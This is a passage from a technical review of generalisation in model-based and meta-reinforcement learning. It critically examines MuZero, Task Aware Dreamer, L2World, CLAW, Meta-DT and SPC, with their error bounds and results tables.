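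Anand and colleagues think the losses help by making the world model more accurate. In the game Chaser, plain MuZero's latent state lost the character's exact position five steps ahead, and adding reconstruction preserved it. But the scores don't fit this example well, because MuZero scored 0.24 on new Chaser levels with or without reconstruction. Either of the other losses raised the score to 0.89. In Climber, reconstruction did raise the score, from 0.42 to 0.76.

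A more accurate model is not enough for an agent to learn to recover from wrong turns. In Maze and Heist, every version of MuZero scored below the benchmark's reference minimum of zero on new levels. LEEP had its clearest advantage in the same two games.

### MuZero on new robot tasks

To test generalisation to new reward functions, the study used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up. The agents trained from images on 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted tasks they had never practised. In a further test, they trained on the new tasks for 10 million steps. The table gives success rates.

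| Training tasks | Test | Model-free | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| 10 | New tasks, zero-shot | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| 10 | New tasks, after training | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 | Training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| 45 | New tasks, zero-shot | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 45 | New tasks, after training | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

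MuZero beat the model-free agent on new tasks but still failed most of the time. The reconstruction loss barely changed zero-shot success, and with 10 training tasks the other two losses reduced it to about 17%. MuZero did much better with new goal positions within a familiar task, succeeding every time when the arm had to reach, push or pick up an object.

Earlier meta-RL methods had success rates of 32–40% on the new tasks. The comparison with MuZero isn't direct, because they trained for about 400 million steps against its 50 million, received the exact state instead of images, and could practise briefly on each new task.

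Anand and colleagues suggest four reasons for the weak transfer. The training data may cover too few of the situations that matter in a new task. The model may keep only the features that affected rewards in training. The agent must still explore to find out what the new task rewards. Its 15-frame memory may be too short for that exploration. The second reason cannot be the whole explanation, since reconstruction should have preserved the missing features but did not improve zero-shot success. The last two are unrelated to how well the model predicts motion.

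### What an agent loses by ignoring rewards

If tasks differ only in their rewards, an agent can identify the task only from the rewards it receives. *Task aware dreamer for task generalization in reinforcement learning* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) works out what an agent loses without this information by comparing policies that use only the current state, those that also use past states and actions, and those that use past rewards as well.

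Suppose an agent faces one of two equally likely tasks, running forwards or running backwards. A step in the right direction earns 1, and a step in the wrong direction earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knows the task earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that ignores its rewards earns 0.5 per step on average, or 5 in total, whatever it does. Remembering its past movements doesn't help, because movement works the same way in both tasks. An agent that remembers its rewards can try one direction, learn from the first reward which task it is in, and earn 9.5 on average.

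Ying and colleagues measure how far tasks conflict with a quantity called Task Distribution Relevance (TDR). For a state $s$ it is

$$D(s) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max_a Q^*_w(s,a)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[Q^*_w(s,a)\right],$$

where $Q^*_w(s,a)$ is the expected return in task $w$ from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The left-hand term is the average value of choosing the best action for each task separately. The right-hand term is the value of the best single action for all tasks. If one action is best in every task, the TDR is zero. The name is a little confusing, because a high value means that the tasks require different actions.

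In the running example, the right direction is worth 10 and the wrong one 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The TDR is therefore 10 − 9.5 = 0.5. Theorem 3 of the paper turns this into a lower bound on the loss of any policy $\pi$ that uses only the current state:

$$J^* - \mathbb{E}_w\left[J_w(\pi)\right] \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D(s)\right],$$

where the average runs over the states that $\pi$ visits. Here $J^*$ is the average return of an agent that knows each task in advance, which is a stricter standard than the Bayes-optimal policy. In the example, the bound is 0.5/0.1 = 5, exactly the actual loss. The argument has three steps:

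1. The tasks share their dynamics, so a policy that ignores rewards visits the same states and takes the same actions, with the same probabilities, in every task.
2. In each task, the policy's loss is the discounted sum of what it gives up at each step, which is the value of the best action minus the value of the one it took.
3. Averaged over tasks, the value of the best action is the first term of the TDR. The average value of the action taken cannot exceed the second term, so the policy gives up at least $D(s)$ in every state it visits.

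The first step also explains why remembering states and actions does not help. The policy's average return equals its return in a single task with the average reward function, and a single fully visible task always has an optimal policy that uses no memory.

The paper's worked example, in which a robot must either walk or lie flat, contains a mistake. Its formulas for $Q^*$ do not depend on the action, which would make the TDR zero, but the paper gives 0.5. That value would be correct if the reward depended on the action, as it does in the running example.

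The experiments match the theory. The original Dreamer scored 992 out of about 1,000 when one robot had to learn both standing and walking, because walking upright satisfies both tasks. It scored 450 when the robot had to learn both walking and lying flat.

### Task Aware Dreamer

Ying and colleagues' Task Aware Dreamer (TAD) makes two changes to Dreamer. It adds the last reward to the memory update, so that $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$, and it trains the model to identify the current training task from $h_t$ and $z_t$. The TAD-CE version predicts the task's number, while TAD-SC learns vectors that are similar for data from the same task and different for data from different tasks. Both versions need task labels during training but not at test time.

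MAMBA also gives its model the rewards, so TAD's main addition is the task loss. Ying and colleagues argue that a more certain belief about the task reduces the agent's loss. That holds only when the evidence justifies the certainty, but the task loss trains the model to recognise a fixed set of training tasks. LEEP's comparison agent could identify its training levels almost perfectly and gained nothing on new ones. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether TAD helps on unseen tasks.

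In the main tests, a simulated cheetah and a walker had to run within 0.2 of a target speed. The training speeds were 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3, and the test speeds were 1 and 2.5. A pendulum had to hold its pole within a given range of angles, and the test ranges again lay between the training ranges. Apart from any rewards, the agents received only images. The table gives average returns on training and test tasks over five seeds.

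| Agent | Cheetah, train / test | Pendulum, train / test | Walker, train / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 250 / 3 | 88 / 87 | 198 / 10 |
| MAMBA | 568 / 476 | 154 / 121 | 105 / 100 |
| TAD-CE | 937 / 910 | 284 / 164 | 241 / 157 |
| TAD-SC | 919 / 907 | 204 / 144 | 159 / 104 |

Dreamer's scores on the cheetah problem match the theory's prediction. Its return of 250 is about a quarter of the maximum, as it would be if the agent always ran at one of the four training speeds. It earned almost nothing at the two test speeds.

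TAD's result on the cheetah is strong and consistent, with a standard deviation of 22 on the test tasks. The results on the other two problems are less clear. On the walker, TAD-CE's test return of 157 has a standard deviation of 130, and TAD-SC did about as well as MAMBA. In an ablation, giving Dreamer the rewards helped somewhat, but adding the task loss as well helped more.

In recordings, the cheetah accelerates until it reaches the target speed and then holds it. This suggests that it handles new speeds by speeding up until the reward appears, which would work for any target it passes through, without identifying the task in advance. The strategy might also work a little above the fastest training speed, but all the test speeds lay between training speeds.

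On a larger problem with 100 training speeds and 30 test speeds, where the agents received the robot's state, TAD also had a higher average return (−47) than VariBAD (−58) and Dreamer (−169). When the robot's mass changed instead of its target speed, TAD scored only slightly higher than Dreamer, at 738 versus 712. Dreamer can infer mass from the robot's movements, so it depends less on the rewards.

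TAD depends on receiving informative rewards early enough. When the cheetah's target range narrowed from 0.2 to 0.1 on either side, TAD's test return fell from 877 to 492, with very large differences between seeds. Ying and colleagues also construct a family of $n$ tasks in which only the last action of an episode can earn a reward, and each task rewards a different action. No policy can do better than guess within a single episode, but an agent that remembers earlier episodes could rule out one action at a time, as in the door problem.

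## Recognising a known environment or learning a new one: cart-poles and mazes

Task Aware Dreamer's extra loss trains its model to recognise which training task it is in. A model with enough memory could also work out the rules of a new environment from what has happened there so far, without matching it to anything from training. Both abilities are forms of in-context learning, in which a network's weights stay fixed and its predictions improve as its context (the recent observations and actions it receives) grows. *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies both in world models, with error bounds and with experiments on cart-poles, mazes and simulated houses.

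### Matching and counting

Environment recognition needs a separate predictor $\hat p_i$ for each of the $n$ training environments $w_1, \dots, w_n$, all stored in the network's weights. The context $C$ only determines how much weight each predictor gets. When states are visible, the prediction for the next observation $o$ after action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\hat p_{\text{ER}}(o \mid s, a, C) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid s, a, C)\; \hat p_i(o \mid s, a).$$

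Environment learning uses no list of training environments. In its simplest form it counts how often each observation followed the same state and action in the context:

$$\hat p_{\text{EL}}(o \mid s, a, C) = \frac{N(s, a, o)}{N(s, a)}.$$

Suppose a robot has trained on two floors, one where a step forward succeeds 90% of the time and one where it succeeds 50% of the time. It is then placed on a floor where steps succeed 70% of the time, and after 1,000 steps about 700 have succeeded. If the robot can only choose between the two floors it knows, it will pick the 50% floor, because that record is more probable there than on the 90% floor. Its estimate will then stay 20 percentage points too low however long it walks. If it instead estimates the success rate by counting how many steps succeed, it will get about 70%.

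### The two error bounds

Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the total variation distance (half the $L_1$ distance) between the predicted and true distributions of the next observation in a new environment $w_0$. With a context of $T$ steps, the bound for recognition is

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p_{\text{ER}}, p_0) \le \min\left[\frac{\alpha\,(n-1)}{3\sqrt{T}},\; \max_{i,j} \mathrm{TV}(p_i, p_j)\right] + \min_i \mathrm{TV}(\hat p_i, p_0).$$

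The fraction covers the risk of picking the wrong training environment. The other quantity in the brackets, the largest difference between two training environments, limits how much this risk can matter. The number $\alpha$ is at least 1 and is large when two environments are the same almost everywhere but differ sharply in a few places, like two mazes that differ by one door. The last term is the distance from the new environment to the best-matching training environment, and more context does not reduce it.

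For learning, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p_{\text{EL}}, p_0) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,|O|\,|S|\,|A|\,\ln(4|O|/\delta)}{T}}, \qquad \text{if } T > 4\,|S|^2|A|^2 \ln(4|S||A|/\delta),$$

where $|O|$, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of observations, states and actions. This bound has no residual term and falls as $T^{-1/2}$, but it needs a long context. With 10 states, 10 observations, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, it applies only beyond 4 × 40² × ln 3,200, or about 52,000 steps. At that point it gives √(800 × ln 800 / 52,000), or about 0.32.

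An error of 0.32 is too large for planning. The MrCoM bound on returns is uninformative once the model's error exceeds about 0.005, and the learning bound falls to that level only after about 214 million steps.

Counting does much better than this. If all ten observations are equally likely, its average error falls to 0.32 after about 600 steps and to about 0.03 after 52,000. The condition on $T$ is also stricter than necessary. It ensures that the context covers all 40 state-action pairs fairly evenly, but a standard sharper inequality would guarantee this after only about 2,400 steps. The bound drops below 1, the largest possible distance, after about 5,300 steps.

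### Coverage, rewards and a gap in the recognition bound

The theorem assumes finite sets of states, observations and actions, and perfect inference of the current state. It also assumes that every step of the context draws its state and action independently, with all pairs equally likely. Real trajectories violate this sampling assumption, since an agent moves between neighbouring states and a trained agent mostly repeats what earns reward. For a state-action pair that never occurs in the context, the counting formula gives 0/0.

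The analysis doesn't include rewards or policies. Wang and colleagues argue that rewards would be straightforward to add because they can usually be derived from the state or observation. That isn't true when tasks differ in their reward function, as on the half-circle. The theorem bounds prediction error, whereas the half-circle results bounded a policy's regret.

A more serious problem is that the recognition bound can fail in the unseen environments it is meant to cover. Suppose the training floors had success rates of 100% and 50%, and the new floor has 98%. The closest match is the 100% floor, at a distance of 0.02, and after 10,000 steps the bound is about 0.023. But the recogniser picks the environment that makes the context most probable, and a robot never slips on the 100% floor. After the first slip on the new floor, the recogniser therefore switches permanently to the 50% floor,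 giving an error of 0.48.

The proof does not account for this because it assumes the context came from the best-matching training environment instead of the new one. The failure depends on a predictor being completely certain, much like a prior that gives the true task no weight. If the predictor for the 100% floor gave slips a probability of 0.1%, the recogniser would settle on the right floor. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, for instance that no stored predictor assigns near-zero probability to a possible event.

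### Which ability does a network acquire?

Wang and colleagues use the bounds to predict which ability a network will acquire, assuming it is the one with the lower bound on the training environments, where the residual term is close to zero. Many simple environments should then favour learning, because the recognition bound grows with $n$ and the learning bound grows with the size of the environment. Long training should favour recognition, because the stored predictors take time to become accurate. If the training environments are all alike, a network needs neither ability, since one predictor works for all of them.

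The argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, because it compares upper bounds rather than actual errors. With 8,000 environments and $\alpha = 1$, the fraction in the recognition bound falls below 1 only after about 7 million steps. But if the environments are clearly different, the chance of confusing any two falls exponentially with $T$. If the average divergence between environments were 0.1 per step, then by the proof's estimate a recogniser could pick the right one out of 8,000 with 99% probability after about 136 steps.

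If all tasks come from the training set, exact recognition with the right prior is the best possible predictor, so a network that minimised its training loss perfectly would always try to match its task to one from training. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) found that transformers trained on a large but finite number of regression tasks can learn new ones by departing from the optimal estimator for the training tasks.

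Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, give a better account of when this happens. They trained small transformers to predict sequences from $K$ Markov chains with ten states each, which are like tiny environments without actions. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network learned to recognise the chain and retrieve its transition probabilities from the weights. With more, it learned to find earlier occurrences of the current state in the context and average what followed them, which is the counting formula. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it later switched from counting to recognition with further training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same temporary generalisation at moderate task diversity.

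Gibson and colleagues also changed the thresholds experimentally. When they slowed down the part of the network that learns to count, the threshold of 94 roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was in, the threshold rose about tenfold. This threshold therefore depends on how quickly the network learns each of these two partial solutions relative to the other. The threshold near 7,000, which they estimated by extrapolation, seems to depend on how many chains the network can store. An error bound includes neither relative learning speed nor storage capacity.

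Counting worked in sequences of 256 states in the main comparison. The bound in Theorem 1 would apply to a chain of this size only after about 2,700 steps.

### Cart-poles: the number and the range of environments

To test their predictions, Wang and colleagues built L2World, a world model that trades some image quality for a long memory. An encoder compresses each observation into a single vector. Linear attention layers then update a fixed-size memory, so the computation per step doesn't grow with the context. The model predicts the next vector, and a decoder turns it back into an observation.

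In the cart-pole experiments, the environments differ in their physical constants and in the shape of the cart and pole. These settings fall into two ranges, Scope 1 and Scope 2. Each model trained on 25.6 million steps, in episodes of 200 steps. A model with 4 environments therefore trained on 32,000 episodes from each, and a model with 8,000 environments trained on 16 from each.

The model trained on one environment showed no in-context learning and worked only in that environment. The model trained on four did well in those four and much worse in new ones, as expected if it was recognising known environments. The model trained on 8,000 environments from both scopes did best in new environments. Training on 8,000 from Scope 1 alone gave roughly the same performance as training on 16 from both scopes, and both models did much worse than the best one.

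The comparison between scopes is the paper's clearest evidence about a shifted distribution, because the model trained only on Scope 1 was tested on cart-poles from a range it had not seen. Training on thousands of extra environments from outside that range did not make up for the gap. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found something similar for transformers trained on linear functions, where each function was a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap on one side of the sphere, and the test tasks came from the opposite side. Transformers generalised once the cap's polar angle reached about 120°, and this threshold stayed almost the same when the sphere had more dimensions.

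A theoretical result in a simplified setting supports this. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) constructs a task with zero probability density under the training distribution and proves that a transformer trained on sufficiently diverse tasks has negligible error on it. The input distribution stays the same in this result.

The model trained on 8,000 environments did worse than the one trained on 4 early in the context, and overtook it only after about ten steps. Some of the same researchers found a similar tradeoff for policies in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, where those that generalised better also needed more diverse tasks and longer adaptation.

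As predicted, over-training made the model generalise worse. Wang and colleagues compared an early version of the model trained on four environments with the fully trained version. The early version did worse in those four environments but considerably better in new ones. This matches the shift from counting to recognition in the Markov chains, although nobody examined the cart-pole model's internals to check that it had changed its method.

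Models trained on few environments can sometimes transfer to new ones. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) trained small transformers on a single dynamical system and found that they could predict a different one. It repeated this with 100 pairs of systems and related the prediction error to how much the new system differed from the training system.

### Mazes: Dreamer with 32,000 and with 128

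The maze experiments used images. Each maze had a random layout on a 15 × 15 grid, with random textures, objects, cell sizes and camera properties. The models trained on either 32,000 or 128 mazes, always with 320 million frames in total. Trajectories were either long (10,000 frames) or short (100 frames). The tests used new mazes from the same generator, so the task distribution did not change.

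The comparison included NWM, a navigation model that predicts each frame from the previous four, and DreamerV3 without its policy. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios, in decibels (dB), for next-frame predictions. Higher is better, and a rise of 10 dB means the squared error is a tenth as large.

| Model and training mazes | New mazes, 1 frame | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Training mazes, 10,000 |
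|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, 32,000 | 16.81 | 20.48 | 21.40 | 22.65 | 22.12 | 21.89 |
| Dreamer, 128 | 14.26 | 14.54 | 14.09 | 13.46 | 13.50 | 22.43 |
| L2World, 32,000 | 16.37 | 21.24 | 23.17 | 24.66 | 24.65 | 25.05 |
| L2World, 128 | 17.54 | 19.43 | 20.96 | 21.54 | 21.52 | 26.00 |
| L2World, 32,000, short | 18.45 | 19.24 | 19.63 | 20.29 | 20.31 | 20.48 |
| NWM, 32,000 | 16.20 | 16.71 | 17.00 | 17.37 | 17.85 | 21.06 |

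After training on 32,000 mazes, Dreamer's predictions in new mazes improved from 16.81 to 22.12 dB as the context grew, cutting the squared error by about 70%. After training on 128 mazes, with the same architecture and amount of data, its predictions in new mazes worsened from 14.26 to 13.50 dB. In the 128 training mazes, the same model's predictions improved from 17.13 to 22.43 dB, so it did use its memory, but in a way that did not help in new mazes. Dreamer can therefore adapt to unfamiliar mazes within a context, provided it has trained on enough different mazes.

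The fall of 0.76 dB is probably too small to show that context made predictions worse. NWM uses only the last four frames, yet its score in its training mazes rose by 3 dB between frames 100 and 1,000, so some of the variation must come from something other than memory, such as how hard particular frames are to predict. The lack of any improvement and the gap of about 9 dB between familiar and new mazes are much firmer evidence.

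Diversity doesn't fully explain the difference either, because L2World improved by 4 dB in new mazes after training on the same 128 mazes. It also gained far more from long training trajectories than from short ones. In their presentation of the work, Wang and colleagues say that L2World has a context of up to 10,000 frames and Dreamer has one of under 1,000.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the models used their contexts differently by shuffling 20% or 50% of the observations in the context and leaving the actions alone. The shuffling hurt L2World more when it had trained on 32,000 mazes than when it had trained on 128, as we would expect if the more broadly trained model relied more on the context and less on its weights. They also compared the model's memory on trajectories from four new mazes that differed only in the arrangement of their walls. Trajectories from the same maze tended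 to have similar memory states, so the memory contained some information about the layout.

Still, a model can adapt to a new maze without matching it to a stored one or counting its transitions. L2World made more than half of its gain in new mazes within the first ten frames. Those frames show the textures, the camera's height and its field of view, but little of the map. A model that has learned how images depend on these properties only has to estimate a few numbers, as DALI does with gravity. This would also explain how a context of 10,000 frames can be useful, even though the learning bound in Theorem 1 applies only after about 13 billion steps if we simplify a maze to 225 cells, four directions and 17 actions.

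Better next-frame predictions may not help an agent plan. When Dreamer predicted eight frames ahead in new mazes, its score peaked at 17.74 dB with 100 frames of context and fell to 16.14 dB with 10,000. L2World gained only 0.4 dB over the same range. Dreamer normally trains its policy on predictions 16 steps ahead. This study did not train or test any policy.

### Transfer to ProcTHOR houses

ProcTHOR generates furnished houses that look more realistic than the mazes. Wang and colleagues trained models on either 5,000 or 40,000 trajectories from these houses and tested them in new houses. Some L2World models had first trained on mazes. Every model also trained on houses, so the experiment tests how well skills from the mazes carry over to further training, not zero-shot transfer.

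| Model | Maze training | House trajectories | 1 frame | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2World | None | 5,000 | 15.49 | 18.22 | 19.02 | 19.74 | 19.81 |
| L2World | 32,000 mazes | 5,000 | 16.46 | 20.23 | 21.05 | 21.89 | 22.04 |
| L2World | 128 mazes | 5,000 | 19.16 | 19.60 | 20.20 | 20.94 | 16.46 |
| L2World | None | 40,000 | 21.57 | 22.67 | 23.39 | 24.92 | 22.98 |
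| L2World | 32,000 mazes | 40,000 | 17.21 | 22.81 | 24.32 | 25.40 | 23.94 |
| Dreamer | None | 40,000 | 19.82 | 22.61 | 23.99 | 23.51 | 22.76 |

With 5,000 house trajectories, pretraining on 32,000 mazes raised L2World's score at every context length. Pretraining on 128 mazes helped up to 1,000 frames, but the score then dropped sharply. With 40,000 house trajectories, maze pretraining added only about 1 dB or less from 10 frames onwards, and it lowered the score at the first frame by more than 4 dB.

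L2World's lead over Dreamer, which Wang and colleagues describe as substantial, depends on the context length. The maze-trained L2World was behind Dreamer at the first frame (17.21 against 19.82 dB), led by only 0.2 dB at 10 frames and 0.3 dB at 100, and was clearly ahead from 1,000 frames onwards. The L2World without maze training was behind Dreamer at 100 frames (23.39 against 23.99 dB).

All three models trained on 40,000 trajectories got worse between 1,000 and 10,000 frames. The house trajectories were only 2,000 frames long, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training on them weakened the long memory L2World had acquired in the mazes. It is also unclear how much variety the larger dataset added, because the paper's overview lists 5,000 and 40,000 environments but the appendix mentions only 336 training houses.

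### Generating weights from the context

*Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palafox and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) presents CLAW, which adapts a world model by changing its weights, whereas L2World and Dreamer keep their weights fixed and adapt through memory. In CLAW, a second network reads a few episodes of random actions and outputs small corrections to the world model's weights, without any gradient steps at test time. This network turns each recorded transition into a vector and averages the vectors. Gibson and colleagues found the same averaging in the circuit that their transformers used for recognition, although they also showed that such a circuit can sometimes generalise.

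One test used a small world model to control both a simulated cheetah and a two-legged walker. Adding the averaged context to the model's input gave a return of 556, and using it to scale the model's internal signals gave 714. CLAW scored between 548 and 917, depending on the size of its corrections. The largest corrections had 72% as many parameters as the world model.

Each of CLAW's families contains between 2 and 20 environments, and CLAW was tested on the same environments it was trained on. Judging by the cart-pole experiments, a network trained on so few environments would probably recognise each one rather than learn it afresh. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil acknowledge that CLAW learns to produce corrections only for environments it was trained on, and leave better generalisation to future work.

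## World models trained on fixed datasets: Meta-DT, contextual latent models and MetaSTAR

CLAW identifies an environment from episodes of random actions, so the choice of actions reveals nothing about it. In offline meta-RL, the agent learns from a fixed dataset for each training task and cannot collect its own experience until the test. The policy that recorded each dataset, called the behaviour policy, has usually been trained on that one task, so its actions, unlike random ones, are a clue to which task it is. At test time, the agent has to infer the task from its own actions, and the same clue can mislead it, a problem known as context shift.

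### How a behaviour policy can mislead the encoder

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor and faces one of two equally likely tasks. In the "left" task, a step left earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and a step right earns it with probability 0.3. In the "right" task, the probabilities are reversed. Each dataset comes from a policy that has learned its task and steps in the better direction 95% of the time.

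Suppose that at test time the robot is in the left task, steps right and earns nothing. That outcome has a probability of 0.7 in the left task and 0.3 in the right task, so the robot should give the left task a probability of 70%. But unrewarded steps to the right make up 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5% of the left dataset and 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5% of the right one. An encoder that has learned to tell the datasets apart would give the left task a probability of 3.5/32, or 11%, so the robot would step right again. After three failures in a row, the encoder would give the left task a probability of 0.2%, when the correct figure is 93%.

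The standard formula for the belief over a hidden task leaves out action probabilities, on the assumption that they don't depend on the task. In these fixed datasets they do depend on it, so the encoder learns to treat actions as evidence of which task it is seeing.

Fixed datasets also cause policy shift. The new policy may prefer actions that are missing from the data, and if the agent overestimates their value, it has no real experience to correct the mistake.

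### Meta-DT: a task vector for a decision transformer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-DT*, address context shift with a world model that has two parts. An encoder reads the last four states, actions and rewards and outputs a task vector $m_t$ of 16 numbers. Two decoders, $R$ and $P$, use this vector to predict the next reward and state:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r_t - R(s_t, a_t, m_t)\right)^2 + \left\|s_{t+1} - P(s_t, a_t, m_t)\right\|^2\right].$$

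After this training, the encoder stays fixed and supplies $m_t$ to a decision transformer, a network that treats control as sequence prediction. Given a target return and the recent states and actions, it predicts the next action in the dataset. Meta-DT can also use a short segment of its own earlier experience as a prompt, choosing the segment that the world model predicted worst. It does not use the world model to generate imagined experience or to plan.

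Wang and colleagues argue that a world model suits this problem because an environment's dynamics and rewards don't depend on who collected the data. This is true, but the encoder still has to infer the task from stored experience. In the corridor, an encoder trained to predict rewards would minimise its error on the stored data by using the misleading 11% belief. Training on prediction forces the vector to describe rewards and dynamics, but the encoder can still use actions as evidence. Recording each task with several different policies would address the cause more directly.

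The main experiments used 45 training tasks and 5 held-out tasks from the same distribution. The data came from policies that scored a third to a half as much as an expert. In this literature, "few-shot" means the agent first collects a few episodes in the new task, and "zero-shot" means it does not. The weights stay fixed in both cases.

In Ant-Dir, where a four-legged robot must run in an unknown direction, Meta-DT had a few-shot return of 412, compared with 287 for the best of four earlier methods. The zero-shot returns were 369 and 236. Its zero-shot lead was smaller when the robot's physics varied, with returns of 342 compared with 330 on a hopper and 397 compared with 355 on a walker. Data quality mattered more than the choice of method. With 30% expert data, few-shot returns in Ant-Dir rose to 908 for Meta-DT and 870 for the best earlier method.

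### Meta-DT on the missing quarter of the circle

For the OOD test, Wang and colleagues trained on Ant-Dir directions from 0 to 1.5π and tested on directions from 1.5π to 2π. Meta-DT's few-shot return was 413, nearly the same as its in-distribution return. The four earlier methods scored between 142 and 282.

The test is easier than it sounds because 2π is the same direction as 0. The missing quarter therefore has training directions on both sides, and every test direction is within 45 degrees of one. The reward depends on speed along the target direction, so a robot that always ran in the nearest training direction would keep about 90% of its return on average. That would be about 371, more than any earlier method scored. Meta-DT's result is good, but it is evidence that the method can fill a gap between training directions, not that it can extrapolate far beyond them.

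Wang and colleagues credit the world model's ability to extrapolate, but they ran their ablations only on in-distribution tasks. Removing the task vector lowered the Ant-Dir return from 412 to 290, while removing the prompt lowered it to 369. The task vector is clearly useful, but the ablation doesn't compare it with a vector trained in some other way, so it can't show that the vector works because it was learned by prediction.

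### SPC: predicting latent states several steps ahead

Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Latent World Models for Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, do compare different ways of training the encoder. Their method, SPC, turns each recorded transition into a vector of ten numbers and averages these vectors to get the task vector $m$. A second encoder turns each state $s_t$ into a discrete latent code $c_t$. The world model $D$ then predicts the next five codes, feeding each prediction into the next step:

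$$L_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{h=0}^{4} \gamma^h \left[\mathrm{CE}\left(D(\hat c_{t+h}, a_{t+h}, m),\, c_{t+h+1}\right) + \left(R(\hat c_{t+h}, a_{t+h}, m) - r_{t+h}\right)^2\right].$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the actual next code a high probability. The target codes come from a slowly updated copy of the state encoder. This objective is called temporal consistency, and it doesn't require the model to reconstruct the original states.

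Like TAD-SC, SPC adds a contrastive loss that groups the task vectors by task. A standard offline algorithm then trains the policy on $c_t$ and $m$. To limit policy shift, it estimates values using only actions in the dataset. In the main experiments, the world model is used only to train the two encoders.

A theorem in the paper bounds the error in a policy's estimated value by the sum of the errors from the latent codes, the dynamics model and task inference. The bound has the same form as MrCoM's, so it also becomes uninformative at very small errors. Separating the three errors still helps diagnose where the model fails. Nakhaei and colleagues estimated them using extra networks that received the true task identity, and the task inference error was usually the largest.

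### SPC between and beyond its training tasks

The table gives zero-shot returns with 20 training tasks and six random seeds. The "finger" is a simulated robot finger that spins an object on a hinge. Where two parameters vary, the table lists speed first and body-part length second.

| Problem | Training range | OOD test values | SPC, in-distribution | SPC, OOD | Best other method, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
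| Cheetah, speed | −10 to −6, −2 to 2, 6 to 10 | −6 to −2, 2 to 6 | 706 | 756 | 623 |
| Finger, speed | −15 to −9, −3 to 3, 9 to 15 | −9 to −3, 3 to 9 | 943 | 948 | 823 |
| Walker, speed | −5 to −3, −1 to 1, 3 to 5 | −3 to −1, 1 to 3 | 786 | 773 | 767 |
| Cheetah, speed and length | 3 to 8; 0.4 to 0.6 | 1, 2, 9, 10; 0.3, 0.35, 0.65, 0.7 | 935 | 866 | 849 |
| Finger, speed and length | 5 to 10; 0.15 to 0.25 | 3, 4, 11, 12; 0.1, 0.12, 0.27, 0.3 | 972 | 887 | 846 |
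| Walker, speed and length | 2 to 4.5; 0.2 to 0.4 | 1, 1.5, 5, 5.5; 0.1, 0.15, 0.45, 0.5 | 937 | 788 | 706 |
| Hopper, log of mass factor | −1.5 to 1.5 | −2 to −1.5, 1.5 to 2 | 566 | 583 | 551 |
| Walker, log of friction factor | −1.5 to 1.5 | −2 to −1.5, 1.5 to 2 | 578 | 474 | 485 |

The first three tests are interpolations, and SPC's returns barely changed or rose. The cheetah probably did better on the OOD speeds because they are slower than many of the training speeds and so easier to reach. The other tests are moderate extrapolations. SPC's returns fell by between 7% and 16% when speed and length varied, and by 18% when friction varied. In the friction test, SPC had no advantage over the other methods.

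The paper also includes a test that varies the ant's direction, where SPC's return fell from 756 to 411. The printed training range, −π to π, covers every possible direction, so it is probably a misprint, and we can't tell how far this test went beyond training.

SPC did much worse on entirely new tasks. After training on 10 Meta-World tasks for a robot arm, it succeeded in 84% of attempts on those tasks and 15% on five new ones. With 45 training tasks, it succeeded in 59% of attempts on the training tasks and 24% on new ones. The best other methods succeeded in 5.5% of attempts on new tasks after training on 10 tasks, and 18% after training on 45.

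SPC also did far better than DreamerV3 on in-distribution tasks when both were trained on the same fixed data. For example, DreamerV3 scored 179 on the cheetah speed tasks and −4 on the ant direction tasks, while SPC scored 664 and 650. But the scores were close when the hopper's mass varied, at 555 for DreamerV3 and 580 for SPC. Nakhaei and colleagues suggest that Dreamer struggles when tasks need very different policies, and that its policy may exploit errors in the model. The default DreamerV3 also doesn't receive past rewards as input, which would explain much of this pattern by itself.

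### Which loss deserves the credit?

To isolate the encoder's training, Nakhaei and colleagues gave every variant the same latent codes and changed only the loss for the task vector. These are the few-shot returns on OOD tasks:

| Problem | Contrastive loss only | Temporal consistency only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | 755 | 487 | 968 |
| Finger, speed | 869 | 767 | 979 |
| Walker, speed | 783 | 508 | 833 |
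| Cheetah, speed and length | 865 | 867 | 861 |
| Finger, speed and length | 810 | 838 | 851 |
| Walker, speed and length | 793 | 757 | 792 |

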